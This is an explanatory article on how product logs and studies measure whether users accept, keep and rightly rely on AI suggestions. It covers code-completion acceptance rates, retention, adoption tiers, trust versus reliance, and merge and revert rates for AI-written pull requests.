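# Measuring whether users act on a model's suggestions, and whether they were right to

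## What counts as acting on a model's suggestion

A suggestion is any output of a model that a user can apply, change, ignore or refuse. For example, a code editor proposes the next line, a hospital system warns a doctor about a prescription, pricing software recommends a price, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) asks for permission to run a command. Companies that sell such software often log users' responses and summarise them as an acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted suggestions divided by a stated count of suggestions, usually those that users saw. Researchers study the same behaviour in experiments, where they can also check whether the suggestion was right.

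People can easily read too much into an acceptance rate. Suppose a student needs a line of code that adds one to a counter, and her editor suggests `count--`, which subtracts one. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They built a code completion tool called Clover, had it deliberately suggest some unsuitable lines, and studied 55 first-year programming students using it. There are five questions to ask about the student's case: did she use the tool, did she apply the suggestion, did she keep it, was it right, and did it help her?

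Using the tool is weak evidence that someone applies its suggestions. All 55 students had Clover running, but ten of them never used the Tab key to accept a suggestion that they then left unedited. The average student ignored about 36 suggestions.

A student who presses Tab may still change the line to `count++` a moment later. In Clover's logs, students made this kind of correction about as often as they left the line alone. On average, they took and immediately edited 17.7 suggestions, and took 17.1 with Tab and left them unchanged, though a few heavy users pull both averages up. A line that is left unchanged at first may still be gone by the end of the week.

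If a student leaves `count--` in place, the log records a suggestion accepted and kept, even though her counter runs backwards. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab also accepted a larger share of the planted errors (rank correlation 0.73). This is partly arithmetic, because a student who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the errors too. But a high acceptance rate alone is no evidence that a student was picking out the good lines.

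A right suggestion can also make no difference. The student may have been about to type `count++` anyway, so the tool only saved her a few keystrokes. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, with a chance to revise each answer after seeing a model's advice. The doctors followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but their accuracy rose by only 1% on average. A wrong suggestion doesn't always do lasting harm, either. In the Clover study, the correlation between accepting planted errors and passing the final tests was −0.17, too weak among 55 students to distinguish from no relationship. Whether a suggestion helped depends on its incremental effect, which is the difference between the result and what the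 user would have done without it.

### Adoption, acceptance, reliance and override

Tool adoption belongs to the first of the five questions. It is the share of eligible people who use a feature in a given period, and very little activity may count as use. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard counts anyone who has performed at least one intentional action in the past 28 days as an active user. Young, a consultant who proposes a rival measure, objects that such a dashboard doesn't distinguish an employee who tries the assistant twice a week from one whose whole job has changed around it. Microsoft also publishes a finer scale, on which a "habitual" user is someone active in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. This scale is a better measure of habit, but it doesn't show whether the person used anything the assistant produced.

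Acceptance is the logged act of applying one suggestion. Attitudinal acceptance is a person's stated willingness to use a technology, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Reliance means that a person's decision follows the model's suggestion. An override is a decision to go against a suggestion or to dismiss an alert.

Acceptance and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Of the 55 students using Clover, 34 typed out a suggestion by hand at least once instead of pressing Tab. They relied on the model, but a log of Tab presses alone would not show it. A programmer who accepts a line to see how it looks in place and then deletes it has accepted the suggestion without relying on it. Neither term implies that the user was right to follow the suggestion. Following a wrong suggestion is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

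Other writers define these terms differently, so readers who move between fields have to check each time. *A Web-Based Acceptance-Facilitating Intervention for Identifying Patients’ Acceptance, Uptake, and Adherence*, a randomised trial of online programmes for pain, measures "acceptance" as a questionnaire score from 4 to 20 for the intention to use a programme, and tracks uptake and adherence as separate outcomes. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a study of an electronic mail system, takes actual usage as its objective measure of "acceptance". The review *Technology adoption review for ageing well* treats acceptance as a perception and adoption as a process that ends in acceptance and full use. Another review, *Technology Acceptance in Mobile Health*, notes that some writers use acceptability, acceptance and adoption interchangeably. Programming research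 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hutchison and colleagues found that earlier studies gave different names to similar behaviour and the same name to different behaviour.

### What the older acceptance research measured

Much of this confusion goes back to work that predates the present tools and is still widely used. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) set out what researchers now call the Technology Acceptance Model, or TAM. The model rests on perceived usefulness, a person's belief that a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Davis measured both and compared them with how much people used the software. Ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in a first study and with future use at 0.59 in a second, and usefulness correlated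 more strongly in both. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease may increase use indirectly, by making a program seem more useful.

By 2003 the field had at least eight competing models. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared them in four organisations over six months, then merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). In UTAUT, three beliefs predict whether a person intends to use a system: that it will help with the job, that it will be easy to use, and that people who matter to them think they should use it. Intention and practical conditions, such as having the right equipment and someone to call for help, then predict use.

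The eight older models explained between 17 and 53 percent of the variance in people's intentions. UTAUT explained 69 percent, and 70 percent in two further organisations. These figures are high for a questionnaire, but they depend on terms that let the weight of each belief vary with age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary. Without those terms, UTAUT explained 27 percent of the variance rather than 69.

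TAM and UTAUT predict whether people intend to use a program, and then how much they use it. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use as time spent in the program, taken from system logs. The programs included an online meeting manager and an accounting package, which the accountants were required to use. The study did not track how users responded to individual pieces of advice. A doctor can rate a diagnostic aid as very useful, open it every morning, and still reject what it proposes for a particular patient. These models can help explain why one department never opens a tool that another uses daily, but they don't measure whether anyone followed a given suggestion or whether they should have.

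### Why researchers measure trust apart from reliance

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue against using a survey about trust in place of a record of behaviour, which would assume that people follow the systems they trust. (XAI is explainable AI, research on making a model's workings understandable to people.) They start from a standard definition by John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one has something to lose. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers use questionnaires, such as a 12-item scale of trust in automation. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can record.

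Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments whose results appear to conflict because they use "trust" to mean different things. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help and found that certain explanations increased "trust", which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the model. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people different explanations of an algorithm for university admissions and found no effect on "trust", which they measured with a survey. Both results may be correct, since the first is about behaviour and the second is about attitude. *How Can I Trust You?* notes a similar usage in driving research, where some researchers call reliance "trust behavior".

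The evidence suggests that trust and reliance can differ quite a lot. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both ("dependence" is their word for reliance) and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that improving it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A company that improved its model and then surveyed its users' trust could therefore easily overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

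Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. People under a heavy workload may follow a system they doubt, and confident people may ignore one they think well of. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a model to save time or to find out what it can do. The two are still linked. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the system, and through that trust relied on it somewhat more. Trust seems to be one of several influences on reliance, and a poor substitute for measuring reliance itself.

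Measuring reliance directly is also not enough, because a person can rely on a model even when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes "appropriate reliance", which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of those studies used novices, so most of the evidence comes from people without special expertise in the task.

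### Four forms of suggestion

How a log records acceptance depends on how the software presents the suggestion. An inline completion appears at the cursor, and the user either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. Even for inline completions, the counting rules differ. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts every press of Tab as an acceptance. Hutchison and colleagues exclude suggestions that the student immediately edits or deletes, and include those that the student types out by hand. On Clover's averages, the first rule gives about 35 acceptances per student and the second about 18, for the same students in the same session.

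Rejecting a completion is just as hard to define. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* counts a cancellation when the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. It separates these actions from continuing to type, because a deliberate cancellation is more likely to signal annoyance. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) classifies a rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, meaning that the developer dismissed the suggestion without considering it.

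An interruptive alert, by contrast, stops the user and usually warns against something she is already doing, such as prescribing two drugs that interact. She accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, and overrides it by clicking through and carrying on. Either response can give a misleading picture of the alert's effect. A doctor may override the warning but order extra blood tests because of it, in which case the alert changed the patient's care but the log shows a dismissal. She may also cancel the order for an unrelated reason and appear to have taken the advice.

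With a recommended number, people can go part of the way. Researchers handle this with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommended number − first estimate)

If a shop manager meant to charge £100, the software recommends £120 and she settles on £115, the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it in full. For choices between categories, researchers instead use the switch fraction, or how often people abandon their first answer for the model's.

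Both measures need an answer from the person before they see the advice. A product that shows its recommendation immediately never collects that first answer, so it can record only agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't distinguish people who followed the model from people who already had the same answer in mind. With ranked lists, whoever designs the log also has to decide what counts as acceptance, such as whether a recruiter who opens the third candidate has accepted the ranking. A rule that counts only the top candidate will give a much lower rate than one that counts any candidate on the first page.

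The last form is a request to approve an agent's action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Acceptance is easy to log as a click on a button, but the click has more serious consequences than a press of Tab because it sets off the action. A programmer can edit a bad line of code before running it, but nobody can edit an email that has been sent, so for such actions it makes little sense to measure whether the user kept the suggestion. If a user can give standing permission for all actions of a certain kind, a single click also accepts many later actions that she may never see, and the number of logged approvals can fall while the agent does more.

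Conversations with chatbots fit none of these forms well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures assume a clear moment when a person accepts or rejects advice, but people using a chatbot ask, read, object and ask again, and the model can influence how they frame a problem without recommending anything. They ask, for example, whether someone who agrees with a model's argument for an option but does not choose it has relied on the model. For writing, coding and planning, they suggest measuring how many of the model's words or suggestions the user adopts.

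## Computing an acceptance rate from product logs

Inline code completion is the easiest kind of suggestion to measure, but the software discards some suggestions at several steps before a user can press Tab to accept them. A company that logs every step can therefore calculate several different acceptance rates from the same week's work.

### From opportunity to acceptance

An opportunity is a moment when the tool could make a suggestion. *The Golden Metrics*, an undated post by Nick for the coding-tool company Codeium, counts one whenever the user does something in the editor, such as typing a character. This count doesn't show whether the programmer wanted help. It also shifts when the tool changes. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes how JetBrains, which makes programming editors, tested a small model that blocked about 20% of requests for completions. The number of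 completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, apparently because users then worked differently and created more opportunities.

A generated suggestion is text that the model has finished producing. Counting these shows how much output the company paid to compute, but many of them never reach the screen. Sometimes the user types another character while the model is still working, and the text no longer fits. This happens most often with long suggestions. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), a paper about Meta's completion tool CodeCompose, notes that they can take a few seconds to arrive. In other cases a filter hides the suggestion, either because the code would not compile or because the user seems likely to reject it. In JetBrains's cloud service, only 31% of generated completions appear on screen. Unless the log records why each suggestion was not shown, an analyst can't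 tell whether the model was too slow or the filter removed it.

A display event records only that a suggestion appeared in the editor. The user may not have read it, since a fast typist can overwrite a suggestion almost at once. For this reason, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), an earlier paper on CodeCompose, counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. This is a rough test of whether someone saw a suggestion, because a programmer can look away while it is on screen. Hutchison and colleagues log the time between a suggestion's appearance and the user's first action of any kind, which lets an analyst choose a cut-off later.

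The denominator can also be too high if the log counts each reappearance of a suggestion as a new one, because a suggestion that the user ignored twice then adds two. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which the editor stopped showing an ignored suggestion again in a different visual form.

The last event is acceptance, in full or in part. GitHub's *Glossary* (2024) counts full and partial acceptances together, so taking one line of a ten-line suggestion raises the count as much as taking all ten. The logs used in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also record what fraction of each suggestion the developer took. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) adds a "strong acceptance rate", which leaves out suggestions that the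 user accepts and then deletes.

Suppose a tool has 10,000 opportunities in one week. The model generates 6,000 suggestions, the editor displays 4,000 of them, 3,200 stay on screen long enough to read, and users accept 1,200.

| Denominator | Count | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 10,000 | 12% |
| Suggestions generated | 6,000 | 20% |
| Suggestions shown | 4,000 | 30% |
| Suggestions seen | 3,200 | 37.5% |

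All four rates are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Someone paying for the computing will care that users accepted 20% of what the model produced. Someone studying how programmers judge the suggestions will prefer 37.5%, because it leaves out the ones they had no time to judge. The rates can also move in opposite directions. If a faster model shows 5,000 suggestions and users accept 1,400, the rate per suggestion shown falls from 30% to 28%, while the rate per opportunity rises from 12% to 14%. A manager who looked only at the rate per suggestion shown would conclude that the tool had got worse.

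### Averaging over users

Suppose one user accepts 180 of 900 suggestions and another accepts 60 of 100. Pooling their suggestions gives 240 accepted out of 1,000, or 24%. Averaging the two users' rates, 20% and 60%, gives 40%. The pooled rate describes the typical suggestion and depends mostly on heavy users. The average of users' rates describes the typical person, but it gives someone who saw three suggestions as much weight as someone who saw 900, so analysts often set a minimum number of suggestions per user.

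Pooled rates also depend on who is working. If the first user goes on holiday, the pooled rate rises from 24% to 60% even though nobody has changed their behaviour. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports nearly all of its experimental measures per user.

Averaging each user's acceptance rate doesn't remove this problem entirely, because the mix of users can also change. According to ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on early Copilot data, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three. A company that gives licences to many people new to Copilot could therefore see its average fall while every individual's rate is rising. Acceptance also varied with experience. The least active developers on GitHub accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most experienced accepted 26.2%.

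Repeated events from the same person also make a rate less certain than it looks. If 1,000 decisions were independent and users accepted 24% of the suggestions, the standard error would be √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.35 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 27%. But one person's decisions resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues used about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company to build a model that predicted whether a developer would accept the next suggestion. The model was right 97.3% of the time on a test set. Removing the developer's recent acceptance ratio from the inputs lowered its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, more than removing any other input except the editor version.

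The textbook correction multiplies the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of suggestions per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different users' decisions) to 1 (identical). If the 1,000 suggestions came from 50 users who saw 20 each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The data then carry about as much information as 208 independent decisions, and the interval widens to roughly 18% to 30%. With only two users, no formula helps much, because even another thousand suggestions to them would reveal almost nothing about other users' habits.

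When some users see far more suggestions than others, resampling is more practical than the formula. The analyst draws users at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many users as the original data, then recalculates the rate using all of each drawn user's events. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates gives the interval. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* uses this method to test its results for significance. Resampling individual suggestions instead of users is a common mistake, and it brings back the false precision.

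### What GitHub and JetBrains count

GitHub's 2024 glossary defines the acceptance rate as full and partial acceptances divided by the total number of suggestions, and counts accepted lines separately. GitHub's current Copilot reference also covers chat, where each block of code in a reply counts as a separate generation. A programmer who asks for three versions of a function and takes the best has therefore accepted one of three. Clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but selecting the same text and pressing Ctrl+C does not.

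The count of "lines added" includes edits that an agent makes directly in files, but the count of "lines suggested" does not. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents work through a task without asking the user to accept each edit. It gives a sample record with 357 generations, no acceptances, 86 lines suggested and 2,347 lines added. Dividing acceptances by generations gives 0%, and dividing lines added by lines suggested gives about 2,700%, but neither figure measures how a programmer responded to the suggestions.

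Changes in the logging can also look like changes in behaviour. Until July 2026, the reports showed zero suggested lines for Copilot's command-line tool, even when it had suggested some. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced that these lines would now count, and that newer versions of the tool would no longer count the same edit twice. A chart of suggested lines that spans that month therefore has a break in it. Line counts are also missing for users whose company network blocks the editor's reports, though GitHub can still count them as active from its own servers.

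JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, documentation dated October 2026, defines the acceptance rate as accepted lines divided by generated lines. For completions, generated lines are those shown in the editor, and accepting part of a single line counts as one accepted line. For agents, JetBrains counts every line the agent adds or deletes as accepted unless the user rolls it back or discards it. The documentation lists the buttons that count as rolling back or discarding, and does not list deleting the lines by hand.

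A completion counts as rejected until the user accepts it, whereas an agent's edit counts as accepted until the user undoes it. An overall acceptance rate combines the two. Suppose a team sees 1,000 lines of completions and accepts 300, while its agents write 9,000 lines and the team rolls back 500. The completion rate is 30%, the agent rate is about 94%, and the overall rate is 88%. If the team gives more work to agents next month, the overall rate will probably rise even if nobody's opinion of the suggestions has changed.

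### Characters per opportunity

A rate based on suggestions gives a closing bracket the same weight as a whole function. In *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, suggestions of several lines made up only 16% of those displayed but 42% of the characters that users accepted. Counting lines deals with part of this problem. Nick proposes a measure that also covers the earlier steps in the chain:

characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

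The attempt rate is the share of opportunities for which the tool tries to make a suggestion. The feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the user, and the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the user takes. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the last two factors together give the average length of an accepted suggestion in characters. Multiplying all the factors cancels the intermediate counts and leaves the number of accepted characters divided by the number of opportunities.

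In the worked example, the first three factors are 0.6, 0.667 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.12. If an accepted suggestion averages five tokens of three characters each, the result is 0.12 × 15, or 1.8 characters per opportunity. If the company then hides 1,000 of the 4,000 displayed suggestions, and users would have accepted only 50 of those, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 38% (1,150 of 3,000), but characters per opportunity fall slightly, to about 1.73. JetBrains's filter tests produced a similar pattern. The acceptance rate rose by a third to a half of its previous value, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though this fall was not statistically significant with at most 151 users in a group.

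Nick reports 1.27 characters per opportunity for Codeium overall, 1.78 at the end of a line and 0.30 in the middle of one. A larger model raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points but lowered characters per opportunity, because it was slower and many suggestions arrived too late. The engineers had to speed the model up before the change was worth making.

The formula counts characters at the moment of acceptance, so a tool can score well by proposing long passages that users accept and then mostly delete. Nick's further claim that nobody can game the measure is therefore too strong. Codeium's own figures show a gap between accepted and committed code. If programmers only typed single characters and never deleted anything, 1.27 characters per opportunity would mean that Codeium wrote about 56% of the code, but the company measured 44.6% in the code users committed. The post also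 criticises rival tools by name, while conceding that Codeium doesn't know their end-of-line figures.

### Published rates for coding tools

People still quote 30% as the normal acceptance rate for code suggestions. The number comes from GitHub's analysis of 934,533 Copilot users about a year after the product's general release, when Copilot mainly completed code at the cursor. ITPro gives 26% as the rate at launch. Meta's rate for CodeCompose in 2023 was 22%, and it would probably have been lower if it had included the suggestions displayed most briefly. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how much code a tool contributes, since accepted CodeCompose suggestions supplied only 8% of what Meta's developers typed.

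The most recent figure with a clear denominator is JetBrains's, from January 2026. Its users accept about 30% of the cloud completions they are shown, or roughly 10% of those the model generates. Jiang and colleagues don't state a rate for the company they studied, but the accuracy figures for their prediction model imply that developers accepted about one logged suggestion in ten.

| Tool | Date of publication | Rate | Denominator |
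|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2022 | 27.5% | Suggestions shown |
| CodeCompose (Meta) | 2023 | 22% | Suggestions shown for at least 750 milliseconds |
| JetBrains cloud completion | January 2026 | about 30% | Suggestions shown |
| JetBrains cloud completion | January 2026 | about 10% | Suggestions generated |
| In-house tool in Jiang and colleagues | January 2026 | about 10% (implied) | Suggestions logged |

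None of these figures covers agents, which now do much of the work that completions used to do. Companies are also giving the acceptance rate less weight. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the software-measurement company DX, argues that the rate helped show whether the tools solved real problems, and that it matters less now that they clearly do.

### Active users, habitual users and stages of adoption

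Tool adoption concerns people rather than suggestions, so it needs another denominator. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, Microsoft divides active users by enabled users, meaning everyone with a licence. Heather_Poulsen (2024), a Microsoft community manager, explained on a company forum that opening the Copilot pane in Word doesn't make someone active. In one of its reports, Microsoft lets an administrator set the required frequency at one active day in the whole period, one every four weeks or one every week, so two departments with identical behaviour could report different adoption.

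Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* describes a measure that accounts for how often people use Copilot. It divides each licensed user's active days in the past 28 by 12, multiplies by 100, and averages the results. Someone active on eight days scores about 67. The target of 12 days is three a week, and Microsoft says people who reach it are likely to become long-term users. But the average doesn't show how use is spread across a company, which affects the kind of help it needs. A company scores 50 if everyone uses Copilot on six days, and also if half the staff use it on twelve days and the other half never open it.

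Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* sorts people into tiers by their activity over twelve weeks. Habitual users are active in at least nine of those weeks, and power users also average at least 15 actions a week. Among people active in fewer than nine weeks, novices average at least one action a week, low users average less than one, and non-users take none. Microsoft bases the window on research that found habits take an average of 66 days to form, and allows three missed weeks for holidays and other breaks. The tiers depend more on regularity than on volume. A person who asks one question a week for nine weeks is habitual, while a person who performs 200 actions in eight weeks and none in the other four is a novice. For recent rollouts, Microsoft offers a four-week version that requires activity every week, but acknowledges that this measures habit less accurately.

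GitHub groups its users by the features they use, and two days of use in 28 are enough to qualify. Oddly, a programmer who asks Copilot questions every day but never uses it to complete or edit code remains a "passive user". Someone whose only activity is having Copilot automatically assigned to review her work on two days is placed in the higher "Agent first" group, because GitHub counts automatic reviews as well as requested ones.

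Young's August 2026 paper proposes a five-stage scheme that tries to measure whether people's work has changed. People in the first stage, Notice, have access but no recorded activity. They move to Attempt when they first use the tool and to Navigate once they have been active in three separate weeks. Transform requires six active weeks, 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions, and a task success rate of at least 55%. Embed has the same requirements, plus activity in at least 90% of the weeks since first use. The calculation needs a list of everyone with access as well as the event log, because people who never open the tool don't appear in the log.

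Young tested the scheme on six simulated populations of 167 users each. At least 98% of users reached regular use both in a population designed to be healthy and in one designed to use the tool often but superficially, so a count of active users would have shown little difference between them. But 25% of the healthy population reached the Transform or Embed stage, while none of the other population did. Young acknowledges that the thresholds and the simulated populations were developed together, so the test shows only that software can calculate the stages and distinguish the patterns built into the simulation. Nobody has yet shown that a real employee at Transform works differently from one at Navigate. The cut-offs of 12 turns and 55% are proposals, and a long session may also mean that the user is struggling.

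The scheme doesn't work for agents that run on a schedule, because a team will start fewer sessions whether it has successfully handed over a weekly report or given up on the tool. Young suggests recording what happened to each piece of work, including whether a person reviewed and accepted it, overrode it or let it through without review. That part has not been built, partly because production systems often don't connect an agent's output with what a person later did about it.

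## What happens to a suggestion after it is accepted

A log of acceptances doesn't record what happens to a suggestion after the user presses Tab. To find out, the software has to compare the accepted text with whatever is in its place later. The retention rate is the share of suggestions that pass this check, and it depends on how long the software waits before checking and how much change it allows.

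### Measuring retention in the editor

The usual comparison uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the accepted text gives the share that has changed:

share changed = edit distance ÷ length of accepted text

retention rate = accepted suggestions whose share changed is below a threshold after a set time ÷ all accepted suggestions

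Suppose a programmer accepts the line `total = price * qty`, which has 19 characters. After 30 seconds she has not changed it. After two minutes she has added sales tax, and the line reads `total = price * qty * 1.2`. She has inserted six characters, so the share changed is 6 ÷ 19, or 32%. After ten minutes she has replaced the fixed rate with a variable, giving `total = price * qty * (1 + vat)`. The line now has 12 characters more than the original, so the share changed is 63%. With a threshold of 33%, the software counts the suggestion as retained at two minutes but not at ten. If it allows no changes, the suggestion does not count as retained at either point.

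Edit distance counts additions as well as deletions, so a programmer who has kept every character of a suggestion after ten minutes and built on it can have the same edit distance as one who has deleted most of it.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, applied both the strict rule and the 33% rule to users of GitHub Copilot. These are the averages across about 2,000 users:

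| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Less than 33% changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

GitHub could accurately have reported that these users kept either 46% or 86% of what they accepted. Users altered 36% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, so much of the editing happens almost at once. Measuring after ten minutes captures those quick corrections, but a programmer may not run her tests until later, and a colleague may not look at the code until the next day.

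### Retention and how productive programmers feel

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which logged measure best reflected programmers' own experience. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score.

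The result surprised the researchers. The acceptance rate per suggestion shown had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06, and the share still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero.

The choice of denominator explains part of this gap. When the researchers divided surviving suggestions by all suggestions shown, the correlations rose to between 0.17 and 0.23. This measure also reflects how often users accept suggestions, because they can only keep what they have accepted. Knowing whether someone kept an accepted suggestion therefore adds little to a prediction of how productive they feel. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft to tinker with may help a programmer more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

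Even the best correlation, 0.24, is weak, since it means the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the productivity score. Acceptance also varies partly for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the suggestions. For example, people accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at times of the week that were unusual for them.

More seriously, programmers' sense of their own productivity is a poor guide to how much they get done. A programmer who likes Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly without finishing anything sooner. The respondents were volunteers who had joined a preview and agreed to receive emails, and only about 12% of the people contacted gave a usable answer. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, a critique of how companies evaluate these tools, adds that new tools feel faster because they are new,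 and that people tend to give the answer they think a survey wants, especially if management chose the tool. It cites a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, though they had predicted the tools would speed them up.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that perceived and actual productivity can differ, and mention an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but completed tasks no faster. Their survey supports using the acceptance rate as a rough sign of satisfaction, but it gives no reason to stop measuring retention. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company now also optimises for accepted and retained characters.

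### Review comments that lead to a fix

Programmers on a shared project usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can comment on and then merge into the project or close. A reviewer's comment is also a suggestion, and the closest equivalent to accepting it is fixing the problem it describes.

Google and Facebook used this idea well before AI reviewers existed, to judge static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the code. Google's engineers treated a warning as a false alarm if developers chose not to act on it, even when it was technically correct. Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the bugs found by a tool called Infer when they got the reports as a separate list of tasks, but over 70% when the reports appeared during code review. So a fix rate depends on when and where people see a comment, as well as on whether it is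 right.

AI reviewers have so far done much worse than human ones on this measure. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of AI reviewers that run automatically on GitHub, found that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Developers ignored most comments about a pull request as a whole and responded better to comments attached to a particular block of code.

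In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) looked at review comments that proposed specific replacement code in 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change in the same pull request altered the exact line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody undid the change, and the pull request was merged. They measured closeness by dividing the number of terms two pieces of code share by the number of terms in the longer one.

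By this rule, developers adopted 56.5% of 25,673 human suggestions and 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions. That is roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group, but the AI reviewers also made about 73,000 that nobody adopted. The comparison may be a little unfair to the AI reviewers, because a human colleague can often hold up a merge until she gets an answer. About 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with their first comment.

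A suggestion that isn't adopted can still point to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and 16.4% were unnecessary or raised an issue someone had already dealt with. But in 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way. If that share held for all unadopted AI suggestions, these fixes would amount to another 20% of everything the AI reviewers proposed, more than developers adopted directly. That assumption is very uncertain, because most AI comments received no reply and those that did may be unusual.

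Meta has a tool that drafts code to address a human reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) explains that the tool archives a draft when the code's author applies it, discards it, or changes the code it was meant to modify. An analyst who counts only applied drafts will miss cases where the author read the draft and then wrote her own version. Meta also found in experiments that showing the drafts to reviewers slowed reviews considerably, which a fix rate doesn't measure.

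### Merged and reverted pull requests

When an agent writes a whole pull request, people accept its work by merging it. The merge rate is the share of pull requests they merge. If a merged change causes trouble, someone may open another pull request to undo it. The revert rate is usually the share of all pull requests that undo an earlier change.

A merge is weak evidence of approval if nobody looked at the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI, pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely than others to get a formal human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review.

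*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase had other causes, and the main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

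The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as a slight drift, though the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. Pull requests that the company had labelled AI-authored merged about as often as others, after the researchers controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The flat revert rate is somewhat reassuring, because reverts should have gone up if lighter human review had been letting through many more serious bugs.

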